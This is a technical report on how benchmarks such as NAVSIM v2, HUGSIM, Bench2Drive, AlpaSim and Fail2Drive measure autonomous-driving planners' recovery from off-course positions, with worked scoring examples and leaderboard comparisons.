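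To check image quality, they trained the method on alternate frames from eight scenes and compared its pictures with the remaining frames. On LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look (lower is better), their version scored 0.253, against 0.354 for the earlier method Street Gaussians. All of these frames lie on the human driver's path, so the result doesn't show how good the pictures are 2 m to the side, where no real photograph exists for comparison.

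### Weighting the starts

The planner makes a four-second plan from every Stage 2 view, and the simulator scores each plan with the EPDMS. *Code WAM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new planner, reports that the human filter, which excuses a planner for breaking rules that the human driver also broke, applies only to the recorded scenes. This settles the question that Cao and colleagues left open and makes Stage 2 stricter than Stage 1.

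Let dᵢ be the distance from the Stage 1 endpoint to start i, and sᵢ the planner's score from that start. Then

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / (2σ²))

Stage 2 score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The variance σ² is 0.1 m², so the weight falls off quickly with distance. Suppose there are starts 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 m from the endpoint:

| Distance | wᵢ | Share of the total weight | Score from this start | Contribution |
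|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.819 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 m | 0.638 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 m | 0.086 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 m | 0.041 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The Stage 2 score is about 0.53. A plain average of the four scores would be 0.60. The weighted score is lower because the planner failed from a start close to where its own plan would have taken it.

Dividing by the sum of the weights discards the absolute distance. The four distances in the example fit a row of starts 0.5 m apart, with the endpoint level with the row. If the endpoint moves 2 m back along the road, the distances become 2.01, 2.02, 2.12 and 2.15 m, and the nearest start is ten times as far away as before. Each wᵢ shrinks by the same factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million, so their shares don't change and the Stage 2 score is still 0.53.

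This matters because the rows are 5 m apart, so a plan can easily end 2 m from the nearest one. If it ends 2.4 m from one row and 2.6 m from the next, with matching starts in both, the nearer row gets 99.3% of the weight. If the plan reaches 20 cm further, the other row gets 99.3% instead. An average speed difference of 0.05 m/s can therefore change almost all of the starts that determine the score.

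Plans that end far to one side have a similar problem. Suppose the human stayed in a 3.5 m lane and the planner moved into the middle of the next one. The furthest start in that direction is 2 m from the human's line and 1.5 m from the planner's endpoint, and it gets more than 99.9% of the weight in its row. The score then depends on how the planner drives from a start that straddles two lanes, even though its own plan ended in the middle of one. The weights also don't depend on heading or speed. A plan that ends parallel to the road gets the same weights as one that ends at the same point while heading for the kerb.

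If the endpoint is far enough from every start, all the weights round to zero and the formula would divide zero by zero. Chen and colleagues report that the software then gives every start the same weight. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, this happens when the nearest start is more than about 12 m away. At 12 m the nearest start gets nearly all the weight, but slightly further out it gets no more than the others. If the software instead treated any sum below, say, 10⁻¹² as zero, this jump would come at about 2.4 m, which ordinary plans reach. Publishing the distance to the nearest start with each score would show how often either problem occurs.

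Cao and colleagues also tried larger variances, plain averages and averages over the few nearest starts. They chose this formula because its scores agreed best with closed-loop driving (see the section on predicting closed-loop driving).

### Combining the stages

The final score for a scene is the Stage 1 score multiplied by the Stage 2 score. A planner that scores 0.8 from the recorded view and 0.53 from the off-course views gets 0.42. Multiplying the two scores agreed better with closed-loop driving than averaging them did. Cao and colleagues think this is because most subscores are either 0 or 1, and a car that crashes in the first four seconds of a drive shouldn't get credit for the next four.

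Multiplying the two stage scores makes the totals look low. A planner that scores 0.75 in both stages gets 0.56, about the same as the leaders on the public ranking. The total also doesn't measure recovery alone. A score of 0.36 can come from good driving on course and poor recovery (0.9 × 0.4) or from mediocre driving in both stages (0.6 × 0.6), so readers need both stage scores.

The benchmark multiplies the stage scores within each scene and then averages the results. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) and Chen and colleagues both report that the initial views come in pairs, one recorded just before the other, and that the evaluator averages the two combined scores in each pair before averaging over all pairs. The pairs are needed because extended comfort compares two successive plans.

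Cao and colleagues give sizes for two different sets of scenes. The set they used to compare pseudo-simulation with closed-loop driving has 244 initial views and 4,164 artificial ones. The public benchmark, navhard, consists of difficult scenes such as unprotected turns and dense traffic, with 450 initial views and 5,462 artificial ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SV-WAM*, also give 450 as navhard's official size, and Chen and colleagues' count of 5,912 evaluation frames is the sum of its initial and artificial views.

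The distinction affects the claimed saving in computation. Cao and colleagues count 12 artificial views per initial view, or 13 plans per scene, which is about six times fewer than the 80 in an eight-second closed-loop run at ten plans per second. The average of 12 fits navhard, but the comparison set has 17 artificial views per initial view, or 18 plans per scene, which is only about 4.4 times fewer.

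If all 450 initial views form pairs, navhard contains only 225 separate situations. If the standard deviation of their scores is 0.35, which is plausible because scores are often near 0 or 0.9, the average would have a standard error of 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Comparisons between planners are more precise than this suggests because all planners face the same scenes, but a lead of one or two points is still weak evidence that one planner is better.

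### Recoveries that the test leaves out

A car with one corner over the edge of the road fails the drivable-area gate at its starting position, so it would score 0 however well it recovered. Removing such starts keeps automatic zeros out of the results, but it also removes some of the recoveries that matter most. Pseudo-simulation can't test whether a planner recovers from the verge, from deep in the oncoming lane or from the middle of a junction it entered on a red light.

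The remaining deviations are mild. Kieto's proposed test goes up to 3 m and 30 degrees, while Stage 2 stops at 2 m and 20 degrees. Every start also follows a human driver's motion. The weighting makes the test even milder for a planner that drives like the human. If its first plan ends exactly at a start on the human's line, and all the neighbouring starts in that row passed the checks, the central start gets 63% of the weight, the two starts 0.5 m away get 18% each, and those 1 m away get less than half a percent each. Larger offsets get much weight only if the planner's first plan ends near them or the closer starts are missing.

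That is sensible if the aim is to predict how the planner would normally drive, because it will rarely be 2 m off course. It is less useful for finding the offset at which recovery fails. A tester could find that offset from the same images by plotting the unweighted scores against offset size.

The rule that drops scenes with fewer than five starts probably removes some narrow streets, because a car displaced by 1 m there is more likely to be touching something or over the edge of the road. Recovery is also hardest on narrow streets. The test also can't detect a planner that steers back correctly at first and then swings from side to side, because the planner makes only two decisions, four seconds apart.

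### Results on navhard

The table shows part of the public leaderboard as of March 2026. Each pair of figures gives the Stage 1 average followed by the Stage 2 average, and the last column gives the combined score.

| Planner | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 42.8 → 59.1 | 87.3 → 81.1 | 77.5 → 71.3 | 11.4 |
| LTF | 79.5 → 70.2 | 95.1 → 75.6 | 84.1 → 85.1 | 25.1 |
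| SimScale | 99.1 → 94.2 | 99.5 → 92.8 | 69.6 → 75.8 | 53.2 |
| DrivoR | 98.2 → 91.6 | 98.6 → 90.5 | 75.4 → 75.7 | 54.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 98.8 → 90.6 | 93.5 → 86.6 | 100 → 100 | 56.6 |

The constant-velocity planner drives straight ahead at its current speed. LTF (Latent TransFuser) is an older planner that uses only forward-facing cameras. Two more recent planners are DrivoR, from *Driving on Registers*, and SimScale, which trains on simulated off-course driving.

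PDM-Closed leads because of its progress score, not because it recovers best. In Stage 2, SimScale and DrivoR both stay on the road and keep clear of other cars more often than PDM-Closed does. PDM-Closed gets full marks for progress in both stages because the benchmark measures progress against PDM-Closed's own search. DrivoR scores about 24 points lower on progress, which has a weight of 5/16, so its weighted average in each stage drops by between 7 and 8 points, while PDM-Closed's total lead is only 2.1 points.

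The highest navhard score that Chen and colleagues report is 56.70, from a modified version of DrivoR, a planner that generates 64 possible paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score. They added a term to the selection that favours paths consistent with the previous plan, which raised the score from 54.56 without retraining. Their own planner, CodeWAM, scored 50.6. They list 23.1 for LTF, which is probably a slip, since Wang and colleagues and the leaderboard both list 25.1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also claim a new best result on NAVSIM v2. They taught existing planners to detect traffic lights and road signs, and combined this with SimScale's training data.

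DrivoR's gain of 2.14 probably doesn't reflect better recovery. In a separate check, the share of its plans that were consistent with the previous plan rose from 40.2% to 57.8%. If extended comfort rose by the same 17.6 points on the benchmark, it would add about 2.2 points to the weighted average of each stage, enough to explain the whole gain.

Having several paths to choose from made a much larger difference. When Chen and colleagues allowed DrivoR only one of its 64 paths, chosen at random, it scored 39.99. With eight paths it scored 50.96, and beyond 16 it gained almost nothing. Scoring well from difficult starts therefore depends heavily on DrivoR judging paths correctly, as well as generating them.

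Progress since 2025 is harder to measure. According to OpenDriveLab, the winner of the ICCV round of that year's NAVSIM challenge scored 53.06. But the 2025 challenges used a private set of test scenes, so this score isn't directly comparable with those on navhard.

### Does the fall in lane keeping show poor recovery?

The largest drop between the stages is in lane keeping, which LTF passes on 94.2% of the recorded views but only 45.4% of the off-course views. The starting positions explain part of the drop. If the human ended on the centre line, six of the nine sideways positions on the grid are at least 1 m from it, outside the 0.5 m limit. Away from intersections, a planner that held its sideways position would fail from all six. The missing human filter may lower the Stage 2 figure a little further.

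A car that starts outside the limit can still pass if it returns in time. From 1 m off centre, it has to move 0.5 m sideways in 2 s. At 10 m/s, that takes an average angle of 1.4 degrees towards the centre. Starting 2 m off centre takes about 4.3 degrees, and both angles are easy at that speed. But at 2 m/s the car covers only 4 m in 2 s, so it would need to average 22 degrees to return from 2 m off centre, and a car waiting in a queue can't return at all. A failure at normal speed is therefore good evidence of poor recovery, but a failure in slow traffic often isn't.

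The constant-velocity planner provides a useful baseline, since it never tries to return to the lane.

| Planner | Lane keeping, Stage 1 | Lane keeping, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 78.6 | 47.9 |
| LTF | 94.2 | 45.4 |
| DrivoR | 94.8 | 56.0 |
| SimScale | 95.7 | 60.0 |
| CodeWAM | 97.1 | 60.8 |

On the recorded views, LTF scores nearly 16 points higher than the constant-velocity baseline, which can't steer, but on the off-course views it scores slightly lower. LTF's 49-point drop exaggerates how badly it recovers, but the loss of its whole advantage over the baseline suggests that it rarely gets back to the lane centre in time. CodeWAM scores about 13 points above the baseline, so some recovery within the limit is possible.

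The comparison is not exact. If the published Stage 2 rates include the Gaussian weights, the same start can count more for one planner than for another, because their first plans end in different places. A fairer baseline would be how often a car that kept its initial distance from the centre line would pass, using the same starts and weights. Grouping the results by starting offset and speed would also separate slow traffic from real failures to recover.

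Collisions are more worrying, because no car starts Stage 2 in a collision. LTF avoids at-fault collisions on 96.2% of the recorded views but only 77.7% of the off-course views. The constant-velocity planner drops from 88.8% to 83.2%, so it causes fewer collisions than LTF when off course. LTF also makes more progress in Stage 2 (85.1 against 71.3), which may bring it into conflict with more cars.

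### Can the artificial images explain the drop?

LTF learned only from real photographs, so the unfamiliar look of rendered images could lower its Stage 2 scores even if it recovers well. To test this, Cao and colleagues rendered the Stage 1 views from the same positions as the real cameras and measured LTF's driving and perception. For perception they used mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the road, pavement and vehicle regions that LTF marks on a map and the true regions.

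| Images | Position | Perception (mIoU) | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Recorded | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Artificial | Recorded | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Artificial | Off course | 36.9 | 44.2 |

Switching to artificial images lowers LTF's EPDMS by only 1.3 points, even though the planner's perception gets noticeably worse. Moving to the off-course views lowers the score by another 16.8 points, while perception hardly changes. Cao and colleagues conclude that the planner's sensitivity to unfamiliar positions causes most of the drop. The perception results support this, because LTF should have had more trouble finding the road and the other vehicles if the rendering were much worse off course.

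PDM-Closed provides a second check on the effect of rendering because it uses no images. Its drivable-area score still falls from 98.8 to 90.6 between the stages, nearly as much as LTF's, which falls 9.3 points. Rendering therefore need not explain LTF's loss on this metric. On time to collision, however, PDM-Closed loses 6.9 points and LTF loses 19.5. This gap must come from something that affects LTF more, such as weaker recovery or the images.

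These checks are good evidence that artificial images aren't the main problem for LTF, but the result may not hold for every planner. LTF doesn't use side or rear cameras, and a planner that does could be more sensitive to errors in those images. It would be easy to run the same control on such a planner.

The drop from 61.0 to 44.2 also reflects more than the car's displacement. Stage 2 takes place four seconds later, on a different piece of road and without the human filter. It is easier in some ways. The constant-velocity planner stays on the drivable area more often in Stage 2 (59.1%) than in Stage 1 (42.8%), probably because many scenes begin just before a turn that the car has partly completed by Stage 2. A better control would be to render the view from the human driver's own position after four seconds and score a plan from there without the filter. The difference between that score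 and the off-course scores would be due to the displacement and the altered motion and traffic that come with it.

### Why a one-stage score does not measure recovery

Navtest computes EPDMS using only recorded views, so a planner could get a perfect score without ever having returned from an off-course position. The test is open-loop, although Wang and colleagues describe their results on it as closed-loop. Chen and colleagues more accurately call it single-stage.

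Several planners have scores on both sets. The table includes results from *PerceptDrive* (2026) and *IDOL* (2026), two papers on camera-based planners. Wang and colleagues provide the figures for SV-WAM, EponaV2, DriveLaW and DriveVLA-W0.

| Planner | navtest, one stage | navhard, two stages |
|---|---|---|
| CodeWAM | 92.1 | 50.6 |
| SV-WAM | 91.0 | 36.1 |
| PerceptDrive | 90.2 | 34.5 |
| IDOL | 89.6 | 38.0 |
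| EponaV2 | 88.9 | 36.1 |
| DriveLaW | 88.9 | 30.6 |
| DriveVLA-W0 | 86.7 | 24.4 |

On navtest, the top two planners are about one point apart. On navhard, CodeWAM scores 14.5 points more than SV-WAM. EponaV2 and DriveLaW tie on navtest but differ by 5.5 points on navhard. IDOL ranks below SV-WAM and PerceptDrive on navtest but above both on navhard. The best and worst planners are the same on both sets, so navtest is somewhat useful for predicting navhard results, but most of the differences between planners don't show up in its scores.

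Part of the fall comes from harder scenes. *IDOL* also reports a score for navhard's recorded views alone (Stage 1), which separates this effect from that of the off-course views. Its planner scores 89.6 on navtest, 76.2 on navhard's Stage 1 and 38.0 on both stages together. The harder scenes therefore lower its score by 13.4 points, and adding the off-course stage halves the remaining score. Dividing 38.0 by 76.2 gives a Stage 2 score of about 0.50, which is not exact because the benchmark multiplies the stages before averaging.

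Navtest also has little room left for improvement. *OSWAM* (2026) reports a score of 90.3 for both its planner and the human drivers' recorded paths. The human figure looks too low, because putting the human subscores from the same table into the EPDMS formula gives 94.4. The gates are almost all 1, so averaging can't explain the four-point gap, and the 90.3 probably comes from the evaluator that applied the human filter incorrectly. The planner may therefore be further from the human drivers than the equal scores suggest.

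## Recovery in full closed-loop simulation

In a full closed loop, each plan affects the planner's next input. A planner that runs ten times per second makes 200 plans in a 20-second run, compared with two in pseudo-simulation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), which compares the common benchmarks, classifies the original NAVSIM as open-loop evaluation and pseudo-simulation as a step closer to a closed loop.

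The extra decisions expose planners that fail late. Suppose a planner steers back towards the lane centre but overshoots, and each swing is 20% wider than the last. The car in this report's first example has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If it starts 0.3 m off centre, it crosses the lane line on the sixth swing, which takes 12 s at two seconds a swing. A four-second plan from the same start would look like a normal correction.

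Replanning can also help a planner in closed-loop simulation, because the car follows only the first fraction of a second of each plan and the planner can replace the rest. Pseudo-simulation carries out the whole four-second plan, even if its last two seconds lead onto the kerb.

### Why closed-loop scores say little about recovery

A planner is tested on recovery only when it drifts off course, and different planners drift to different places. Suppose two planners each drive 200 scenes. The first goes off course in 4 of them and gets back in 2, while the second goes off course in 100 and gets back in 90. The first recovers only 50% of the time and the second 90%, but the first is the safer driver because it fails in 2 scenes rather than 10. The higher rate also doesn't prove that the second is better at recovering, because the first planner's four drifts may have happened in the hardest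 places.

To compare two planners from the same states, a tester could save every state in which either one went off course and start both planners from all of them. But each planner would sometimes start with a motion history that the other produced.

Four systems that run camera-based planners in a closed loop differ a good deal in what they put in the planner's way:

| System | Images | Other road users | What makes the drive difficult | Score |
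|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroNCAP | Neural reconstruction of recorded drives | One vehicle on a collision course | Random changes to that vehicle's position, angle and speed | 0 to 5, from whether the car crashes and how fast |
| HUGSIM | Gaussian splatting of recorded drives | Replayed, ordinary or attacking vehicles | Inserted vehicles | HD-Score |
| Bench2Drive | CARLA's game engine | Simulated traffic that reacts | One staged scenario per route | Success rate and driving score |
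| AlpaSim challenge, Physical AI AV track | Neural reconstruction of recorded drives | Replayed recordings | The recorded scene itself | Progress, or 0 after a serious failure |

None of them routinely starts the ego vehicle off course, so Gao and colleagues had to add their own offsets to HUGSIM.

### Collision courses in NeuroNCAP

*NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2025) takes its scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. It trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) on about 20 s of real driving from nuScenes, a public dataset. The NeRF is a network that predicts what a camera would see from a given position. The method then removes all moving road users and puts one back as the target, on a course that leads to a crash after about 4 s if neither vehicle changes speed or steering.

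The target can be standing in the ego vehicle's lane, crossing from the side, or coming the other way after drifting over the centre line. Random changes to its position, angle and speed turn each scene into many runs. The score for a run is

score = 5, if there is no collision

score = 4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ / vᵣ), otherwise

where vᵢ is the relative speed at impact and vᵣ is what it would have been had the planner done nothing. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a standing car at 10 m/s. It has about 40 m, and at the simulator's braking limit of 6 m/s² it needs 8.3 m to stop, so the planner can wait about 3.2 s and still score 5. If it brakes too late and hits the car at 4 m/s, it scores 2.4. Braking isn't enough against an oncoming car. If both vehicles are doing 10 m/s and the ego vehicle stops in its lane before the impact, the relative speed only halves and the score is 2.

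This tests emergency reactions, since the ego vehicle is in its lane when the danger appears. The score doesn't measure whether a planner that swerves around the target gets back on course, though that would be a natural recovery test. The formula has no term for leaving the road, so a planner that swerves off the road gets the same 5 as one that returns to its lane.

Training on such situations can help. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) generated collision courses from ordinary recordings and a safe response to each. Where the response was a swerve, the path also rejoined the original route. After fine-tuning on 100 of these scenes, the planner SparseDrive crashed in 28.2% of NeuroNCAP runs, down from 52.7%. Another planner, UniAD, planned much better paths on held-out critical scenes after fine-tuning but improved only modestly in the closed loop. SparseDrive's figure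 probably somewhat overstates the improvement, because its closed-loop results peaked after the second of five rounds of training and the paper reports the results from that round.

### HUGSIM and the HD-Score

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs streets from four driving datasets with Gaussian splatting, which pseudo-simulation also uses, and renders new images during the drive. It can insert any of more than 100 vehicles, which were reconstructed separately and from all sides.

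The public set has 436 scenarios in four levels of difficulty. According to *PlanWAM* (2026), a paper on a planner tested there, Easy scenarios have no inserted vehicles and Medium ones typically have one, moving at constant speed. In Hard scenarios some of the inserted vehicles attack the ego vehicle, and Extreme has more of them. An attacker predicts where the ego vehicle is going, generates a set of possible paths for itself, and picks one that comes close to the ego vehicle without hitting anybody else. It repeats this throughout the run.

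The HD-Score uses the familiar gates and subscores at every time step, averages the result over the run, and multiplies it by R, the share of the route that the car completes:

HD-Score = R × average of [NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C) / 7]

Zhou and colleagues left out a separate progress term because R already measures how far the car gets, and the term would have compared the car's progress with that of PDM-Closed, which is itself imperfect.

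Averaging the score over time suits recovery better than a single all-or-nothing check. A car that gets too close to another for 2 seconds of a 20-second run loses 5/7 of the score for a tenth of the time, so it scores 0.93 if everything else is perfect. Under EPDMS, the planner loses 5/16 of the weighted average for one such moment, however quickly it corrects the mistake.

The averaging barely penalizes crashes, though. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), route completion stops accumulating when the car collides, leaves the road, strays far from the preset path or runs out of time. Suppose a planner drives perfectly for 12 s, covers 60% of the route and hits a wall. With four time steps per second, the last step scores 0 and perhaps three before it fail the time-to-collision check, so the average is still 0.93 and the HD-Score is 0.56.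 A planner that stops safely at the same place and waits there scores 0.60, only 0.04 more.

The limit on straying also restricts what HUGSIM can show about recovery, because a planner that takes a long way back to its route may reach the limit first.

HD-Scores from different papers are often not comparable. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) uses 345 of the 436 scenarios, while *DriveWLA* (2026) uses all of them and a corrected version of the evaluator. DriveWLA's overall score also gives the four source datasets equal weight within each difficulty level, whereas PlanWAM's figure for each level is a plain average over scenarios. The choice of scenarios and evaluator affects the score. DrivoR, for example, has an HD-Score of 35.7 in an evaluation on 345 scenarios and 32.2 in *Lao Siji*, which uses all 436.

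### Short routes in Bench2Drive

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, wanted a CARLA test that could distinguish between planners. The official routes were 7 to 10 km long and full of difficult situations, and because each infraction multiplies the driving score by a penalty, every entry on the leaderboard scored below 10 out of 100. Long routes also made scores vary widely between runs. In their example, three runs each cover 90% of a route but go through zero, one and two red lights. They score 90, 63 and 44.1, with a standard deviation of about 19.

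Bench2Drive therefore has 220 routes of about 150 m, each with one staged situation, such as a car cutting in or roadworks blocking the lane. There are five routes for each of the 44 kinds of situation. Besides the driving score, Jia and colleagues report the success rate, which is the share of routes that the planner finishes in time without any infraction. The two measures can rank planners differently. In their first comparison, the planner VAD had a slightly higher driving score than a version of TCP (39.4 against 36.8) but succeeded on only 10% of routes, against 27%. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) calls Bench2Drive the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving.

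CARLA is a game engine, so it can render the street equally well from any position, and its traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. But a car travelling at 8 m/s covers a 150 m route in 19 s, which leaves little time for late failures. Only one of the 44 situations, ControlLoss, has a name that suggests a disturbance to the ego vehicle itself. It accounts for 5 of the 220 routes, and Jia and colleagues group it with eleven other situations under emergency braking, so even their breakdown by skill has no figure for recovery.

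### The AlpaSim challenge

KE:SAI, NVIDIA and OpenDriveLab organise the 2026 AlpaSim challenge. AlpaSim reconstructs recorded drives and, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026), renders new images at every step from the car's current simulated position. The challenge has one track for nuPlan and one for NVIDIA's Physical AI AV dataset, which contains 1,700 hours of driving. Teams submit their software, and the organisers run it on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. According to KE:SAI, a planner must fit within 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce ten plans a second, because NAVSIM allowed entries that were too large or too slow for a real car.

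On the Physical AI AV track, a run scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 m or more sideways from the route corridor, even if it then recovers. Otherwise it scores min(p/0.8, 1), where p is the car's progress relative to the human driver's. A planner can therefore make up to 20% less progress than the human driver while it recovers and still score 1.

The most detailed results since September come from *Lao Siji*, whose planner finished third on the private scenes. Its developers also tested seven planners on 433 other scenes, which they had used while developing their own. The table also includes an intermediate version of their planner, trained on human recordings but not yet on its own driving in the simulator.

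| Planner | Mean score | Scenes scoring 0 | Left the road or route | At-fault front collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.119 | 349 | 236 | 65 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 299 | 189 | 50 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 245 | 127 | 36 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 217 | 140 | 55 |
| openpilot, unmodified | 0.377 | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| Lao Siji, human recordings only | 0.766 | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 63 | 29 | 31 |
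| Lao Siji, final | 0.907 | 35 | 16 | 15 |

Only py123d_garage, the organisers' baseline, and the final Lao Siji had trained on their own driving in AlpaSim. Every other planner left the road or route at least 2.5 times as often as it hit something ahead.

The Lao Siji team used a form of DAgger in which the expert was a program that used the map to calculate a path back within 2 to 3 s. After five rounds, the car left the road or route in 16 scenes, down from 56, while front collisions stayed at 15. Leaving these corrective examples out of the final training lowered the mean score by 0.117. This is good evidence that learning from its own errors keeps a planner on the road, but the score doesn't distinguish between getting back more often after drifting and drifting less in the first place.

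The software between the planner and the car also affects the result. AlpaSim's controller follows the planned positions with no penalty on steering, so if a plan requires more braking than the brakes can deliver, the controller steers instead and the car spins. This happened in 32 of the 433 scenes when the team passed Lao Siji's plans straight to the controller. Adding the team's speed-control layer stopped the spins and raised the score of the version they tested from 0.785 to 0.908. Without that layer, Lao Siji was level with py123d_garage, so its lead in the table is a result of the whole system, including the layer.

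Replayed traffic can't brake, which complicates the collision counts. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where the human driver's timing was known, the planner's car was ahead of the human, typically by 2 s, so it met crossing traffic that the human had not faced.

In November 2026, KE:SAI released a new version of py123d_garage that learns only by imitation. It uses a front camera, has 68 million parameters and trains in under a day on eight GPUs. KE:SAI reports that it beats NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. The result is for overall driving, and KE:SAI both developed this version and helps organise the challenge.

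### Unusual scenes in Fail2Drive

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether planners have learned to drive or have merely learned CARLA's standard situations. It uses 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an altered version of it. An animal might cross instead of a pedestrian, or roadworks might lack their usual warning sign.

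Across seven learned planners, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives the formula for relative change as 100 × (altered − familiar) / familiar, and averaging the seven planners' relative falls does give 22.8%.

| Planner | Success, familiar | Success, altered | Fall in points | Relative fall |
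|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |

A rule-based planner that knows the true state of the simulator still succeeded on 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them are solvable. The four strongest learned planners dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero when the road was blocked by a wall, usually one printed with a photograph of a road. One of them, TransFuser++, failed even though it has a laser scanner that should detect a wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of all objects but still drove into roadworks after Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones.

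The ego vehicle enters these unusual scenes from a normal position. A planner could fail in them and still be able to recover from a metre off course, so the 22.8% doesn't measure recovery. But the paired design would suit a recovery test. A tester could run each route once from the lane centre and once from an offset, keep everything else the same, and report how much the success rate falls.

### Training by self-play

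Recorded drives don't come with the expert that DAgger needs. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, solved this by making an expert in simulation. Their training had three stages:

1. A small network learned to drive by reinforcement learning, from exact positions and maps instead of images. All the vehicles in a scene used copies of this network, which trained for 25 billion steps.
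2. A camera-based planner then drove every vehicle in Gigapixel, a fast simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. At each state it reached, the simulator made a copy of the scene and let the first network drive on from there. The resulting path became the correct answer for the camera-based planner. This stage took 150 million steps.
3. To move to real cameras, the team paired real images with box drawings of the same scenes. They retrained only the part of the planner that interprets images and left the part that chooses the path unchanged.

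The planner never had a human path as its target. One weakness is that the first network has information about road users that the camera can't see, so the camera-based planner may have to imitate braking for a hazard hidden behind a lorry.

Rowe and colleagues trained two versions of DrivoR this way and compared them with versions that had learned by imitating people. One version produces a single path, and the other picks from 64. These are their HD-Scores on 345 HUGSIM scenarios:

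| Planner | Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | Imitation | 60.3 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| Single path | Self-play | 65.8 | 38.8 | 13.1 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| 64 paths | Imitation | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| 64 paths | Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

The single-path planner gained 12.5 points. The other version's gain of 2.8 is much less certain, since *Lao Siji* puts the uncertainty of one HUGSIM evaluation at about 3 points. Nearly all of that smaller gain comes from the Medium level, where the difficulty is usually one inserted vehicle. On Easy, which has no inserted vehicles, the imitation-trained version did better. The HUGSIM results thus suggest that the planner learned to deal with other cars through self-play, but they are weaker evidence about recovery.

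On Extreme, imitation did better than self-play in both versions. Rowe and colleagues found that the imitation-trained planner with 64 paths tends to drive fast and outruns its attackers, while the self-play version yields and gets stuck. Across all scenarios, the imitation-trained planner collided at 5.27 m/s on average and the self-play version at 1.95 m/s. The HD-Score does not include impact speed, so it does not reflect this difference.

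The two-stage NAVSIM v2 results are more directly relevant to recovery. The table includes a version of DrivoR also trained on SimScale's simulated off-course driving.

| Planner | Training | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 2 lane keeping | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | Imitation | 65.2 | 38.4 | 44.0 | 25.5 |
| Single path | Self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 | 57.7 | 29.5 |
| 64 paths | Imitation | 80.9 | 59.4 | 50.1 | 48.3 |
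| 64 paths | Self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
| 64 paths | Imitation with SimScale data | 84.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 | 54.7 |

Self-play lowered both versions' scores from recorded views and raised their scores from off-course views. Better driving in general would have raised both scores, so this pattern suggests that self-play improved recovery in particular. The lane-keeping results support this. The constant-velocity planner, which never steers back, passes the lane-keeping check in 47.9% of the off-course views. The imitation-trained planners pass at close to that rate, while the self-play planners are 10 and 12 percentage points above it.

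Most of the benefit seems to come from learning in states that the planner reached itself. In another HUGSIM comparison with the single-path planner, plain imitation in Gigapixel scored 18.6, DAgger with only one vehicle under the planner's control scored 30.1, and self-play scored 33.2. The 3.1-point difference between DAgger and self-play is again about as large as the uncertainty of one evaluation. SimScale's off-course examples gave a slightly higher Stage 2 score than self-play, without the drop in Stage 1, so self-play isn't the only way to get this benefit.

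### Rendering far from the recorded path

Reconstructed images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recording car's path. In a closed loop, a small drift produces a slightly wrong image, which may cause a larger drift. A planner that needs to recover therefore has to do so using worse images than a planner that stays on course receives.

Lane markings are especially prone to distortion when the camera leaves the recorded path. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary splatting places the blobs that make up the road at the wrong heights, so lanes that look right from the recorded positions bend when the camera moves sideways. HUGSIM therefore forces nearby pieces of road to be almost flat. On the recorded path, this constraint made images match the photographs slightly less well, lowering PSNR (higher is better) from 28.0 to 27.4. Images from shifted positions became more realistic,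 scoring 0.196 instead of 0.249 on a measure of how far they differ from real photographs in general. Checking images only on the recorded path can therefore favour the reconstruction that looks worse away from it.

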